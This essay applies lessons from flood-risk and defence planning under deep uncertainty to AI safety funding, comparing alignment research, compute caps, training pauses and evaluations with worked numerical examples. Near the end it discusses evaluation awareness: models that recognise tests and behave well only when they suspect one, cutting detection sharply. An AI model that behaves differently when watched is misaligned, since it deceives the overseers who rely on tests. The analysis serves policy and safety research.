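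*Lost in Projection* (Curran, Hardaway and Logan, 2026) examines how 39 climate risk documents published by cities describe future sea-level rise, which scientists widely regard as deeply uncertain, and how planners treated it in 24 decisions or recommendations.

| Treatment of sea-level rise | Documents, by the deepest uncertainty they acknowledge | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A single projection | 5 | 17 |
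| Probabilities | 2 | 5 |
| Several scenarios | 11 | 0 |
| A range without probabilities, or an unknowable future | 21 | 2 |

More than half of the documents acknowledge deep uncertainty somewhere, but planners used a single projection for 71 percent of the decisions. Guidance for southeast Florida, for example, presents a range of sea levels for the years before 2070, then tells planners to "select a projection value" from it. For the years after 2070, when uncertainty is greater, it recommends one high curve.

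The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. The middle column records each document's most cautious passage, while the right-hand column counts what planners used in each decision, and the 17 decisions based on a single projection come from only ten documents. Some decisions also require a single figure, since a sea wall can have only one height, but it is a mistake to choose that height without checking how the wall would perform if the sea rose more or less than expected. Curran and colleagues add that choosing a high figure for safety does not solve the problem, since the worst case may be higher still, and overbuilding wastes money and disrupts communities.

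The sample probably overstates the profession's use of deep-uncertainty concepts, because it comes from cities that already report on climate to an international database. But some cities may do more sophisticated work that they never publish. The two decisions that used these concepts came from Gibraltar, which planned around its own vulnerabilities instead of a single emissions scenario, and O'ahu in Hawaii, which arranged its actions in a sequence that it can change.

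Cost and skill are the obvious obstacles to using these methods, which require specialised knowledge and a lot of data processing. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found that analysts usually apply them on behalf of decision makers, who have little time to learn them. Organisations also have settled procedures for comparing projects, often built around a cost-benefit figure, and a method that identifies the conditions under which a plan fails doesn't fit those procedures. None of the 37 studies considered how an organisation's aims and culture might rule out some of the options it was testing, so a study could favour a robust plan that the agency could never adopt.

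The work that does get done may also have little influence. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* quotes a journal editorial's view that adaptation research had improved understanding and informed plans but had not yet had much effect on whether anyone carried them out.

### What carries over to AI

Water planners can check their physical models. Engineers can compare a simulated river with a century of measured flows, and the Environment Agency can count how often it closes the Thames Barrier. An AI safety planner could run a policy through 1,200 simulated futures as easily as Reclamation did, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check the model against, so success in every simulation would be much weaker evidence for the policy.

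AI companies and governments also react to attempts to restrain them, whereas the sea rises at the same rate whatever London builds. The infrastructure cases give little guidance on such reactions. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich report that only 3 percent of the documents they reviewed included uncertainty about policy, and that the case studies rarely considered how the infrastructure system would respond to an intervention. These responses are among the main points on which models of AI policy differ, such as whether limits on chips would drive developers abroad.

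Speed is a further difference. Reclamation's study took three years, and an equally thorough study of AI policy would describe systems that companies had replaced before it came out. The Thames plan suggests a simple test for any proposed trigger:

latest useful warning = date when the protection must work − time needed to put it in place

The most useful lesson from the Thames is that a warning sign must appear early enough to leave time to respond, and this does not depend on a model of catastrophe. If a government needs three years to pass and enforce a rule, it needs a sign at least three years before the danger. If AI systems could go from harmless to dangerous within one year, there may be no such sign. The government would then have to act on a forecast or shorten the delay, for example by passing the law and training inspectors in advance while leaving the rule inactive.

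AI planners have the advantage of getting some feedback sooner. The Environment Agency must wait years to learn whether the sea is following a new trend, but a regulator can see within months whether developers are obeying a reporting rule, and a funder can soon see whether a grant has produced any research. Funders also make many similar decisions, so they could randomly give some grant panels a single estimate and others a description of the conditions in which each project would fail, then compare the panels' choices and the research that followed. This would test the decision aid on its intended users, though it would not measure how much the grants reduced catastrophic risk.

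## The record in defence planning

Defence planners face opponents who study their plans and look for gaps. Developers and governments also react to AI policy, so the record of defence planning is a closer guide to it than that of flood planning. Yet the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that the intelligence assessments behind many defence decisions leave out how adversaries interact with American plans.

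An opponent's freedom to choose changes what a count of simulated futures means. Suppose a force wins 950 of 1,000 simulated wars. If the 1,000 are a fair sample and nobody can steer which war happens, the chance of defeat is 5 percent. If an opponent knows which 50 wars the force would lose and can start any of them, the chance is close to 100 percent. The probability of each future now depends on the policy:

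expected result of policy i = Σ P(future j | policy i) × (result of policy i in future j)

Real opponents are seldom free enough or well informed enough to use their forces as well as a model allows. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security*, a 2012 review for RAND by Paul Davis, who helped develop many of the methods it covers, describes a combat simulation that bracketed the answer. The simulation first assumed that the enemy used its forces as well as the model allowed, and then that the enemy followed its usual doctrine.

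### One approved war

In the early 1960s, US defence secretary Robert McNamara wanted a common test for the spending plans of rival armed services. According to *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), the Pentagon therefore adopted a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and measured most investments against it. Planners called other wars "lesser included cases" because they assumed that a force able to stop the Soviet army could handle anything smaller.

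Danzig, a former Navy secretary, grants that the Pentagon never fully followed this scheme. Regional commanders worried about their own wars, and the Navy bought attack submarines. The scheme was suited to a slow, bureaucratic opponent like the Soviet Union, whose next moves were unusually easy to forecast.

The theory fails because a smaller war can be hard in a different way. The Abrams tank, designed to fight the Soviet Union, burned more fuel than supply lines in Iraq and Afghanistan could easily deliver, and roadside bombs exposed the weakness of armoured personnel carriers. A regulator would make the same mistake by assuming that measures that contain a rogue AI system will also stop a terrorist using a chatbot.

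Adding a second approved war helps less than it seems to. Davis points out that a label such as "war with North Korea" covers an infinite number of wars, which differ in warning time, allies, tactics and weapons. Mark Cancian (2022), in *Forecasting the World of 2030-2040*, argues that countries end up fighting the wars they did not prepare for, because preparation deters the others. His examples include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the insurgency in Iraq from 2004. If he is right, some surprises result from the plan, and better forecasting of the approved war would not have prevented them.

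### Hedges and hidden assumptions

*National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (Davis, 1989), presented at a conference six weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, proposed an alternative. Planners first describe a future without surprises and a core strategy for it. In the developed version, they then list "branches", the uncertainties they can already name, and prepare a contingent plan for each. They also list shocks, such as the collapse of an ally, that they can't plan for in detail, and hedge against them with reserve forces and research.

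Any one shock is improbable, but a planner who dismisses every shock on a long list will probably be wrong about at least one. If 20 independent shocks each have a 5 percent chance of happening within a decade, the chance that at least one happens is 64 percent.

The remaining part, "environment shaping", means trying to make good futures more likely, for instance through alliances and troops stationed abroad. Planning for the Thames has no equivalent. In AI policy, a treaty that gives rivals less reason to race would be shaping, while trained emergency staff would be a hedge.

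Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed mainly for the US Army, uses the same signposts as an adaptive plan but starts from an existing plan. Critics look for assumptions that the planners never wrote down. For the Abrams tank, they might have listed the assumptions that the enemy would fight with tanks and that fuel would always be close by. This method needs no simulation, so even a small AI safety funder could use it. But critics who consider each assumption separately can miss combinations, as Jones's one-at-a-time tests did.

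### Planning for capabilities

In 2001 the Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning, which prepares forces for a wide range of circumstances, within a budget, rather than for one named war. Its testing method is exploratory analysis. Like the closely related Robust Decision Making, this method varies all the inputs at once, often without treating any case as the baseline. Davis also lists the model's own structure among the things to vary.

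The number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty inputs with three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Davis suggests describing the system first with three to 12 broad variables, then examining the details of only those that turn out to matter. Eight broad variables with three values each give 6,561 combinations, which a computer can run easily. Someone still has to choose the broad variables, and Davis warns that statistical analysis of a detailed model will usually not find them on its own.

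One application from the 1990s used just two variables, the strength of the enemy and the amount of warning. American forces of the time could not have coped with wars that began at short notice. A fairly small force with precision weapons, able to arrive quickly, would have turned many of those likely failures into possible successes, provided that allies were effective and responsive. An analyst who looked only at the standard scenario could easily have missed most of that benefit.

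Large organisations often have models too slow and complicated for this kind of search. For them, Davis recommends a "spanning set", a few test cases that each strain a different capability. A 2008 study of long-range strikes with conventional weapons used three cases, which tested speed, the ability to find moving targets, and the ability to destroy deeply buried ones. A force that passes all three should manage other cases too, but only if the first, broad search found every kind of difficulty. This reasoning is a milder form of the belief in lesser included cases.

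### What officials accepted

Officials took up the general ideas readily. Davis credits the work on hedging and shaping with significantly influencing the Pentagon's late-1990s strategy, "Shape, Respond, Prepare Now". More than 230 people came to a Military Operations Research Society workshop on capabilities-based planning in October 2004. By 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, was arguing for a more balanced portfolio of investments, because spending had focused almost entirely on traditional wars.

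In Davis's experience, senior policymakers were open to analysis of uncertainty, but usually only if it helped them reach a decision. Their representatives were more inclined to insist on the standard cases. Established analytic offices were attached to big models and committee-approved scenarios. The Pentagon also prized consensus, and the people who had to agree were there to protect their own offices' programmes. Leaders who liked ranked lists of priorities had trouble with hedges because hedges rarely rank near the top.

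Danzig suggests that officials avoid conceding uncertainty because doing so weakens their claim to money and status. Michael Fitzsimmons, in a monograph on the Pentagon's use of scenarios, also blames bureaucracy, along with the difficulty of the problem. Congress was dissatisfied enough that its defence act for 2015 called for an independent study of the Pentagon's joint analysis, and RAND (2016) responded to that call.

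Davis's review is an insider's account, and its evidence of success is mostly that the methods were adopted. The best-supported gains are in logistics and came largely from data. The Army could see which spare parts its units were ordering in Iraq and Afghanistan and adjust its stocks quickly. Davis says this recent work had less to do with deep uncertainty than with exploiting rich data.

Another project in the review tested the common belief that regulations were a major burden on weapons programmes. Researchers had 316 staff record their time for a year, and work related to the regulations took up less than 5 percent of it. Collecting data may be enough to settle some disputes that look like deep uncertainty.

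### Twenty years of simulated wars

Munitions are a good test for these methods because planners have to choose a stock before they know what war they will fight. *Estimating Conventional Munitions Requirements* (Kassing, Crawford and colleagues, 1991) found that those planners largely ignored uncertainty. Even for a single type of weapon, the probability of destroying the target can easily turn out 50 percent higher or lower than estimated, according to Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression*. An air force could therefore need anywhere from two-thirds to twice as many weapons as it planned for.

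Twenty-five years later, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied Robust Decision Making to the mix of weapons that aircraft carry. They built a fast model that allocates weapons to targets and put it inside a program that generates 20-year series of military campaigns. They explored many thousands of these series.

Lempert and his co-workers began with a broad range of weapons mixes, then stress-tested some that looked more robust. They defined a "Moderate" and an "Extreme" scenario to show where strategies were vulnerable, and examined how a strategy labelled "Big+Deter-Mixed" performed in each. They found one strategy that held up over a wide range of futures. Its robustness depended on the rules for restocking after each campaign as well as on the target mix.

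How an air force restocks after one war can matter in the next, but an analysis of a single war would miss the difference between restocking rules. In an example with invented stocks, an air force starts with 10,000 guided bombs and 1,000 long-range missiles, and uses 8,000 of the bombs in its first campaign. *Beyond Precision* (2023), a report by the American defence think tank CSBA, prices the bombs at about $34,000 each and the missiles at $1.25 million. Replacing the used bombs would cost $272 million, which could instead buy about 218 missiles. The air force would enter its next war with 10,000 bombs and 1,000 missiles if it replaced the bombs, or 2,000 bombs and about 1,218 missiles if it bought missiles instead. If the next enemy's air defences keep aircraft out of bombing range, the extra missiles are worth more than the 8,000 bombs.

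Opponents also adapt to the stock itself. CSBA lists dispersal, camouflage and defences that keep aircraft at a distance among adversaries' adaptations to precision weapons, all of which raise the number of munitions American forces need. A stock that passes a test against today's targets may therefore be inadequate once the enemy has moved them.

The 2016 study was a proof of concept. It is unclear whether it changed any Pentagon weapons purchases, and later events give little reason to think it did. *Sustained Munitions Production and Lower-Cost Designs* (Tirpak, 2025) describes munitions as a long-standing "bill-payer" in the Air Force budget, cut in peacetime when other needs are more pressing. After more than two years of war in Ukraine and the Middle East, the Air Force was alarmed about supply. Brookings also blames low stocks largely on the services, which rarely make munitions a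 priority, a problem that a better method for choosing the mix can do little about.

### A recommendation to the Air Force

*Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended Robust Decision Making to a new Air Force office responsible for designing the future force. It argued that the method suited investment decisions for which nobody had the evidence to put probabilities on future threats. It also warned that the method would mainly produce trade-off curves and similar comparisons rather than a single answer.

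Air Force staff at a workshop objected that suitable models might not exist or might not be accurate enough, and that the service would have to build the necessary skills almost from nothing with a limited staff. Leftwich and colleagues therefore proposed a modest first test on a single investment decision, which analysts could study in eight to 12 months using mostly qualitative methods. They would not need models of technologies such as hypersonic weapons and artificial intelligence.

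Such a test would do without the computer search for unforeseen failures, as did the 2026 pilot on AI crises by Mengesha and colleagues.

It is also unclear whether the Air Force ever ran the test. Its *AF/A5/7 Capability Development Guidebook, Volume 2C* (2023) sets out how to carry out capability-based assessments, so the older approach was still official practice four years after the recommendation. This is weak evidence about whether staff used Robust Decision Making, since they could have done so within such an assessment.

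### Expecting to be wrong

Danzig thinks long-range forecasts will keep failing however much planners improve them. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics and found few signs that their forecasts were better than those of amateurs or simple extrapolation. American planners in 1990 did not foresee the breakup of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 2001, or the long wars that followed.

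Small causes can also have very large effects. In the 2000 presidential election, a badly designed ballot paper in one Florida county misdirected about 2,000 votes. Danzig argues that Al Gore would otherwise have become president, and that he probably would not have invaded Iraq. Nobody forecasting American wars 20 years ahead would have considered ballot design.

He approves of planning across several scenarios but expects the real future to fall outside them, so he thinks planners should also prepare to change course. He wants the Pentagon to design and build equipment faster, while leaving some decisions until late in a programme. He also wants factories that can switch products, adaptable equipment, more equipment built for short lives, and competition between the services even if that means some duplication.

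Danzig quotes two analysts of space programmes, Owen Brown and Paul Eremenko, who observe that planners make satellites last longer to lower the cost per year, which makes sense only if the threat stays the same. To see the case for shorter lives, suppose one satellite costs $100 million and lasts 15 years, while another costs $50 million and lasts five. Both are useful in their first year, but each year after that a new threat may make them useless.

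| Yearly chance of becoming useless | Cost per useful year, 15-year satellite | Cost per useful year, 5-year satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.7 million | $10.0 million |
| 5% | $9.3 million | $11.1 million |
| 10% | $12.6 million | $12.2 million |
| 20% | $20.7 million | $14.9 million |

The short-lived satellite is the better buy once the yearly chance of the threat changing passes about 9 percent. A planner buying flexibility therefore still has to forecast roughly how often threats change, but past programmes can indicate that, and it is easier than predicting the next threat, which the planner doesn't need to do. Similarly, AI safety funders can't say what AI systems will look like in five years, but they have seen how quickly research on one generation of systems goes out of date.

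Analysts can estimate the cost of other kinds of flexibility. When the Pentagon was considering competition between manufacturers of the Joint Strike Fighter, RAND researchers calculated that competition would have to save 30 percent to pay for itself. As Davis recounts, they advised the Pentagon to stay with one winner for early production but to consider paying to keep a potential rival able to compete for a later upgrade of the aircraft's electronics.

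In a later study from Danzig's own think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Kathryn McNabb Cochran and Gregory Tozzi argued that enthusiasm for agility had gone too far. They called the choice between agility and prediction a "false dichotomy", according to Nextgov's *The future of prediction in an unpredictable world* (2017). Their criticism applies to the organisations that CNAS (2017) describes as giving up explicit prediction in favour of quick reactions. It mostly doesn't apply to Danzig, who wants planners to keep forecasting while preparing for the forecasts to fail.

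### A reason to buy everything

A harder objection is that flexibility has no natural limit. Planners who prepare for any enemy can always think of another war in which an extra ship or missile would help, whereas those who prepare for one enemy can stop when the force is strong enough to defeat it. Davis, who favours capabilities-based planning, admits that in the extreme it can become an exercise in "finding shortfalls and seeking blank checks". He adds that in its early years officials refused to discuss specific adversaries and often never chose what they could afford.

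He replies that a budget was always part of the method. Suppose a force loses 300 of 1,000 simulated wars. Transport aircraft costing $4 billion would prevent 120 of the defeats, missiles costing $3 billion would prevent 100, and minesweepers costing $2 billion would prevent 50, with no overlap. Each purchase looks justified by itself. But a planner with only $5 billion to spend should turn down the aircraft, because the missiles and minesweepers together would prevent 150 defeats.

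Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) reach a compatible result with an info-gap model of defence spending. They find that a government that wants robustness against errors in its model should spend more on certain kinds of defence and less on others, so robustness can be a reason to cut a programme as well as to add one.

Having to choose within a budget doesn't show which choice is right. Counting defeats treats all 300 as equally important and equally likely. If the 120 that the aircraft would prevent include defeats in the most dangerous or most likely wars, the aircraft may be the better purchase. The critics are right that someone has to assess the threats before setting priorities. An expensive option can look excellent on one set of beliefs and wasteful on another, so Davis would show policymakers how the ranking changes with their strategic outlook and leave the judgement to them.

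AI safety funders face the same temptation, because almost any project would prevent a catastrophe in some imaginable future. Before paying for a project on those grounds, a funder should name the grant that the project would displace and compare the two across the same list of futures.

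## Where models of alignment research, compute governance and evaluations differ

To compare two grants across the same futures, a funder needs an account of how each would lower the risk. Researchers, economists and company executives give rival accounts of how alignment research, compute governance and evaluations affect that risk. For each intervention, at least one plausible account implies that it would be useless or harmful.

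### What a year of alignment research adds

In Gan's model, computing power used for safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later date, so early research lowers it for more months than late research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, places less value on early work. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have achieved little, because the AI models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any serious way. He likens it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On his account, a year of research is worth more in 2026 than in 2023, whereas the research-year models reduce the value of work by 20 percent for each year it comes later. His view is convenient for him because it excuses building the models before solving alignment. Still, he has a point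 about timing, since nobody could study how a swarm of AI agents misbehaves before such swarms existed.

Alignment research may also speed up AI development. Gan finds little downside to committing a fixed share of computing power to safety before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the research also advances capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, but a company far enough ahead for others to follow its example also speeds up the field.

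Effects on safety and capability are hard to separate even in a company's own accounts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing power. They would count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they have no crisp definition. In their hypothetical disclosure, capability research takes 64 percent of a company's computing power and other research takes 4 percent. A training method that made a chatbot both safer and more useful would count toward the 64 percent.

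A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these accounts. Suppose a new method would remove 10 percent of the risk if every leading developer used it, but would add back 2 percent for each month it brings powerful AI forward.

| Share of developers that adopt the method | Risk removed, no speed-up | Risk removed, one month's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 8% |
| Half | 5% | 3% |
| One in ten | 1% | −1% |

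The table assumes that every developer carries an equal share of the risk. If one careless developer is enough for a catastrophe, adoption by half the field achieves much less than 5 percent.

### Whether developers use what researchers find

Amodei expects good practices to spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is an executive's anecdote about his own company, and companies can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

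Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines a more precise account, in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. This fits a developer who shares the safety researchers' beliefs but has a rival close behind, or one who lets safety-minded staff choose its concessions up to a fixed limit. It fits badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the developer then chooses whatever satisfies them. Redwood Research considers it plausible that these cases matter more.

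Suppose a developer will give up at most 5 percent of a system's usefulness. It won't use a method that removes 10 percent of the risk but reduces usefulness by 8 percent. Research that cuts this loss to 6 percent won't change that, but cutting it to 4 percent would achieve the full 10 percent reduction in risk. If the developer instead wants to satisfy a regulator who can't tell whether it is using the method, it may not use even the version with the 4 percent loss.

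### Research without researchers

Models that count researcher-years assume that people do the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If people did the other 74 percent at their old speed and spent no time on Claude's share, each researcher could get through at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. If Claude's share were 90 percent, the limit would be ten times as much, and the supply of chips might matter more than the supply of graduates.

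Programmes that train students would be worth much less if AI systems did all the research from the fifth year on. A student whose 58-year career starts in two years would contribute only three years of it. That is a loss of 95 percent of the career, or about half of its value after the usual 20 percent yearly discount.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports a speed-up but not its exact size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment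 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so few outsiders can check the conclusion.

Alignment research may not speed up as much. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) alters the AI Futures Project's forecasting model by splitting research judgement into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which researchers can check. The other is knowing whether a good score reflects anything of value, which is much harder to check. In the altered model, AI improves six times more slowly at the second skill. Much alignment research seems to depend on that skill, because a system that merely looks aligned can score well. If so, human alignment researchers would become more valuable as AI speeds up the rest of the work, and there would still be a case for student programmes.

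### Substitutes or complements

A limit on computing power works only if developers cannot make the same progress in another way, most obviously with better algorithms. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so the limit's effect depends on how far extra research labour can make up for missing experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Write L for research labour, human or AI, and K for the computing power that runs experiments. A common form is

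research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is near zero, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. Suppose L and K both start at 1, then AI raises L to 100, and then a new rule halves K.

| σ | Output after labour rises to 100 | Output lost when the rule halves K |
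|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| Near 0 | 1 | 50% |

If σ is 2, AI researchers multiply progress by 30 and the rule hardly slows it, but if σ is near zero, they add nothing and the rule halves the pace of progress.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) provides a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, but the forecast depends on the form of the equation. In the baseline form, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI could plausibly keep accelerating its own development without many more chips. The alternative form accounts for frontier experiments needing ever more computing power. It gives a σ close to zero, so the acceleration may stall unless the supply of chips also grows. The data on wages and research computing are too thin to settle which form is right.

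The choice matters less for a broad limit than for a narrow one, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. If these systems do nearly all the research labour and a rule halves the computing power for both them and experiments, output in the formula halves whatever the value of σ. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap covers experiments, training and the AI systems that help with both, so its effect depends less on this choice than the effect of a limit on experiments alone.

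Other models of AI improving itself cannot settle the matter because they were built to answer different questions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research tasks are complements, but better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, so people hold progress back less and less. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments by design, so it cannot show the effect of a limit on chips, whatever inputs are used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes these shortages, along with shortages of human labour and data, any of which could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

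Developers' reactions matter as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power. Allowing for this reduces AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80 percent to under 50. In one version of the argument, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

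If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the growth (measured in logarithms), and 55 percent of 80 is 44. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is not the same as total research compute. Tadepalli concludes that the finding supports rules that restrict research compute. The speed-up is the same under both accounts, but they imply different targets for policies meant to slow it.

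### Whether the work moves elsewhere

Suppose American companies are 12 months from a dangerous capability and Chinese companies are 18 months from it. If the American companies take an extra 12 months and the Chinese companies carry on as before, the Chinese companies reach the capability first, after 18 months. The 12-month American delay therefore postpones the capability by only six months.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect the Chinese companies to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If copying provided a quarter of their speed and they lost that entire quarter, they would need 24 months instead of 18, and the full 12-month delay would remain.

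In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives a different reason for confidence. Parrack argues that the American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a lead of a few months, and that chips will speed up research more as AI does more of it. Chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so the advantage does not depend much on which of the two is scarce. It could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies competed with one another, or if export controls broke down. Parrack's argument is a reason to think that the United States could slow down without losing its advantage, whereas Lifland and colleagues' argument is about whether a slowdown would delay dangerous AI worldwide, and gives a reason to think it would.

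### A delay of six weeks, or of two days

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next AI model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial". He explained that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage of his essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

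The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median effect of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's simulation. This means about 94 percent of the delay disappears before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

The figure assumes that research and development continues during the pause, with staff still looking for better algorithms and existing AI models still helping them. According to ronbodkin, computing power in the Project's model also grows on a fixed schedule, so it keeps growing throughout. When pretraining resumes, the company can use everything it learned in the meantime. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this unused progress an overhang and expect it to allow rapid catch-up after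 almost any kind of slowdown.

A rough formula shows what other assumptions would give:

lasting delay = length of pause × share of progress that stops × share of the loss that nobody makes up

| What happens during the 42 days | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| All progress stops, and nobody makes it up | 42 days |
| Anthropic stops completely, but a rival three weeks behind carries on | 21 days |
| A fifth of progress stops, and nobody makes it up | 8.4 days |
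| A fifth of progress stops, and developers later make up 70% of the loss | 2.5 days |
| A rival level with Anthropic carries on | 0 |

The shares are invented, and the Project's simulation may arrive at its two to three days differently. The main dispute is over how much progress requires a newly pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for later training to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If they are wrong and each advance has to wait for a new pretraining run, the lasting delay would be closer to six weeks.

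In the same simulation, requiring developers to wait before using each new AI model in their own research has much larger effects. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Lifland, maintaining it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

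These estimates agree partly because they come from one simulation. The altered version by ronbodkin gives a sense of how much the simulation's structure matters. In it, AI can outperform top experts at nearly all office work by June 2027 if it learns hard-to-check judgement as quickly as everything else, or by February 2029 if it learns that skill more slowly. This 20-month difference is more than 200 times the effect of Anthropic's pause.

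None of these figures measures the pause's stated purpose, which was to make Anthropic's next AI model better aligned and harder to steal. Six weeks of preparation could achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which a simulation of the training delay alone would leave out. A funder who valued the pause only by how many days it delays dangerous capabilities would probably undervalue it.

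In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not provide an extra year. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of each company's computing power from January 2027 would provide one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests combining a cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows progress immediately while a waiting period has more effect over the long term.

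Slowing capability research can also add risk. In Gan's model, it gives safety knowledge more time to grow but keeps the world exposed for longer at each level of capability. Suppose today's AI systems carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per month, future systems will carry 20 percent in total, and each month of preparation removes a hundredth of that later risk. A month's delay then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and removes 0.2, so total risk falls. If today's systems carried 0.3 percent a month, the same delay would raise total risk. The overhang can also shorten the time available later, though Larsen and colleagues note that this makes a delay bad overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

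### When a test is worth running

A test of an AI model lowers the risk only if the result changes what somebody does. Let d be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, a the share of those findings that lead to action, and c the share of the harm that action prevents. Let x be the extra harm from dangerous models that pass, because their developers relax. If the harm without any testing is 1, then

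expected harm = d(1 − ac) + (1 − d)(1 + x)

Suppose developers act on half of the findings, and action halves the harm.

| Dangerous models caught (d) | Extra harm from missed ones (x) | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | −20% |
| 20% | 0 | −5% |
| 80% | 30% | −14% |
| 20% | 30% | +19% |

The test in the last row does harm, but it would have been mildly useful if developers had ignored the passes. With x at 30 percent, the test has to catch at least 55 percent of dangerous models to do any good. Improving the test is also not always the best way to reduce harm. Starting from the first row, a perfect test would cut harm by 25 percent, whereas acting on every finding from the existing test would cut it by 40 percent.

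Models that recognise tests are the main reason to fear a low value of d. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The share of dangerous models that the test would miss depends on how suspicion changes their behaviour, so it need not be 96 percent. Suppose a dangerous model suspects 96 percent of tests and misbehaves in 80 percent of the rest. The test catches it 80 percent of the time if suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, but only about 3 percent of the time if suspicion always makes it behave well. A model that is just as suspicious during real work might behave well there too, so evaluators need to know how its behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use.

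Longer tests may help with other gaps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test each substantially more capable model for a fixed period before using it for anything else, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. Some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those involving groups of AI agents or long tasks. The rule would hold back a model even if the test found nothing, so part of the rule's value comes from delay, and that part depends on the same assumptions as Anthropic's pause.

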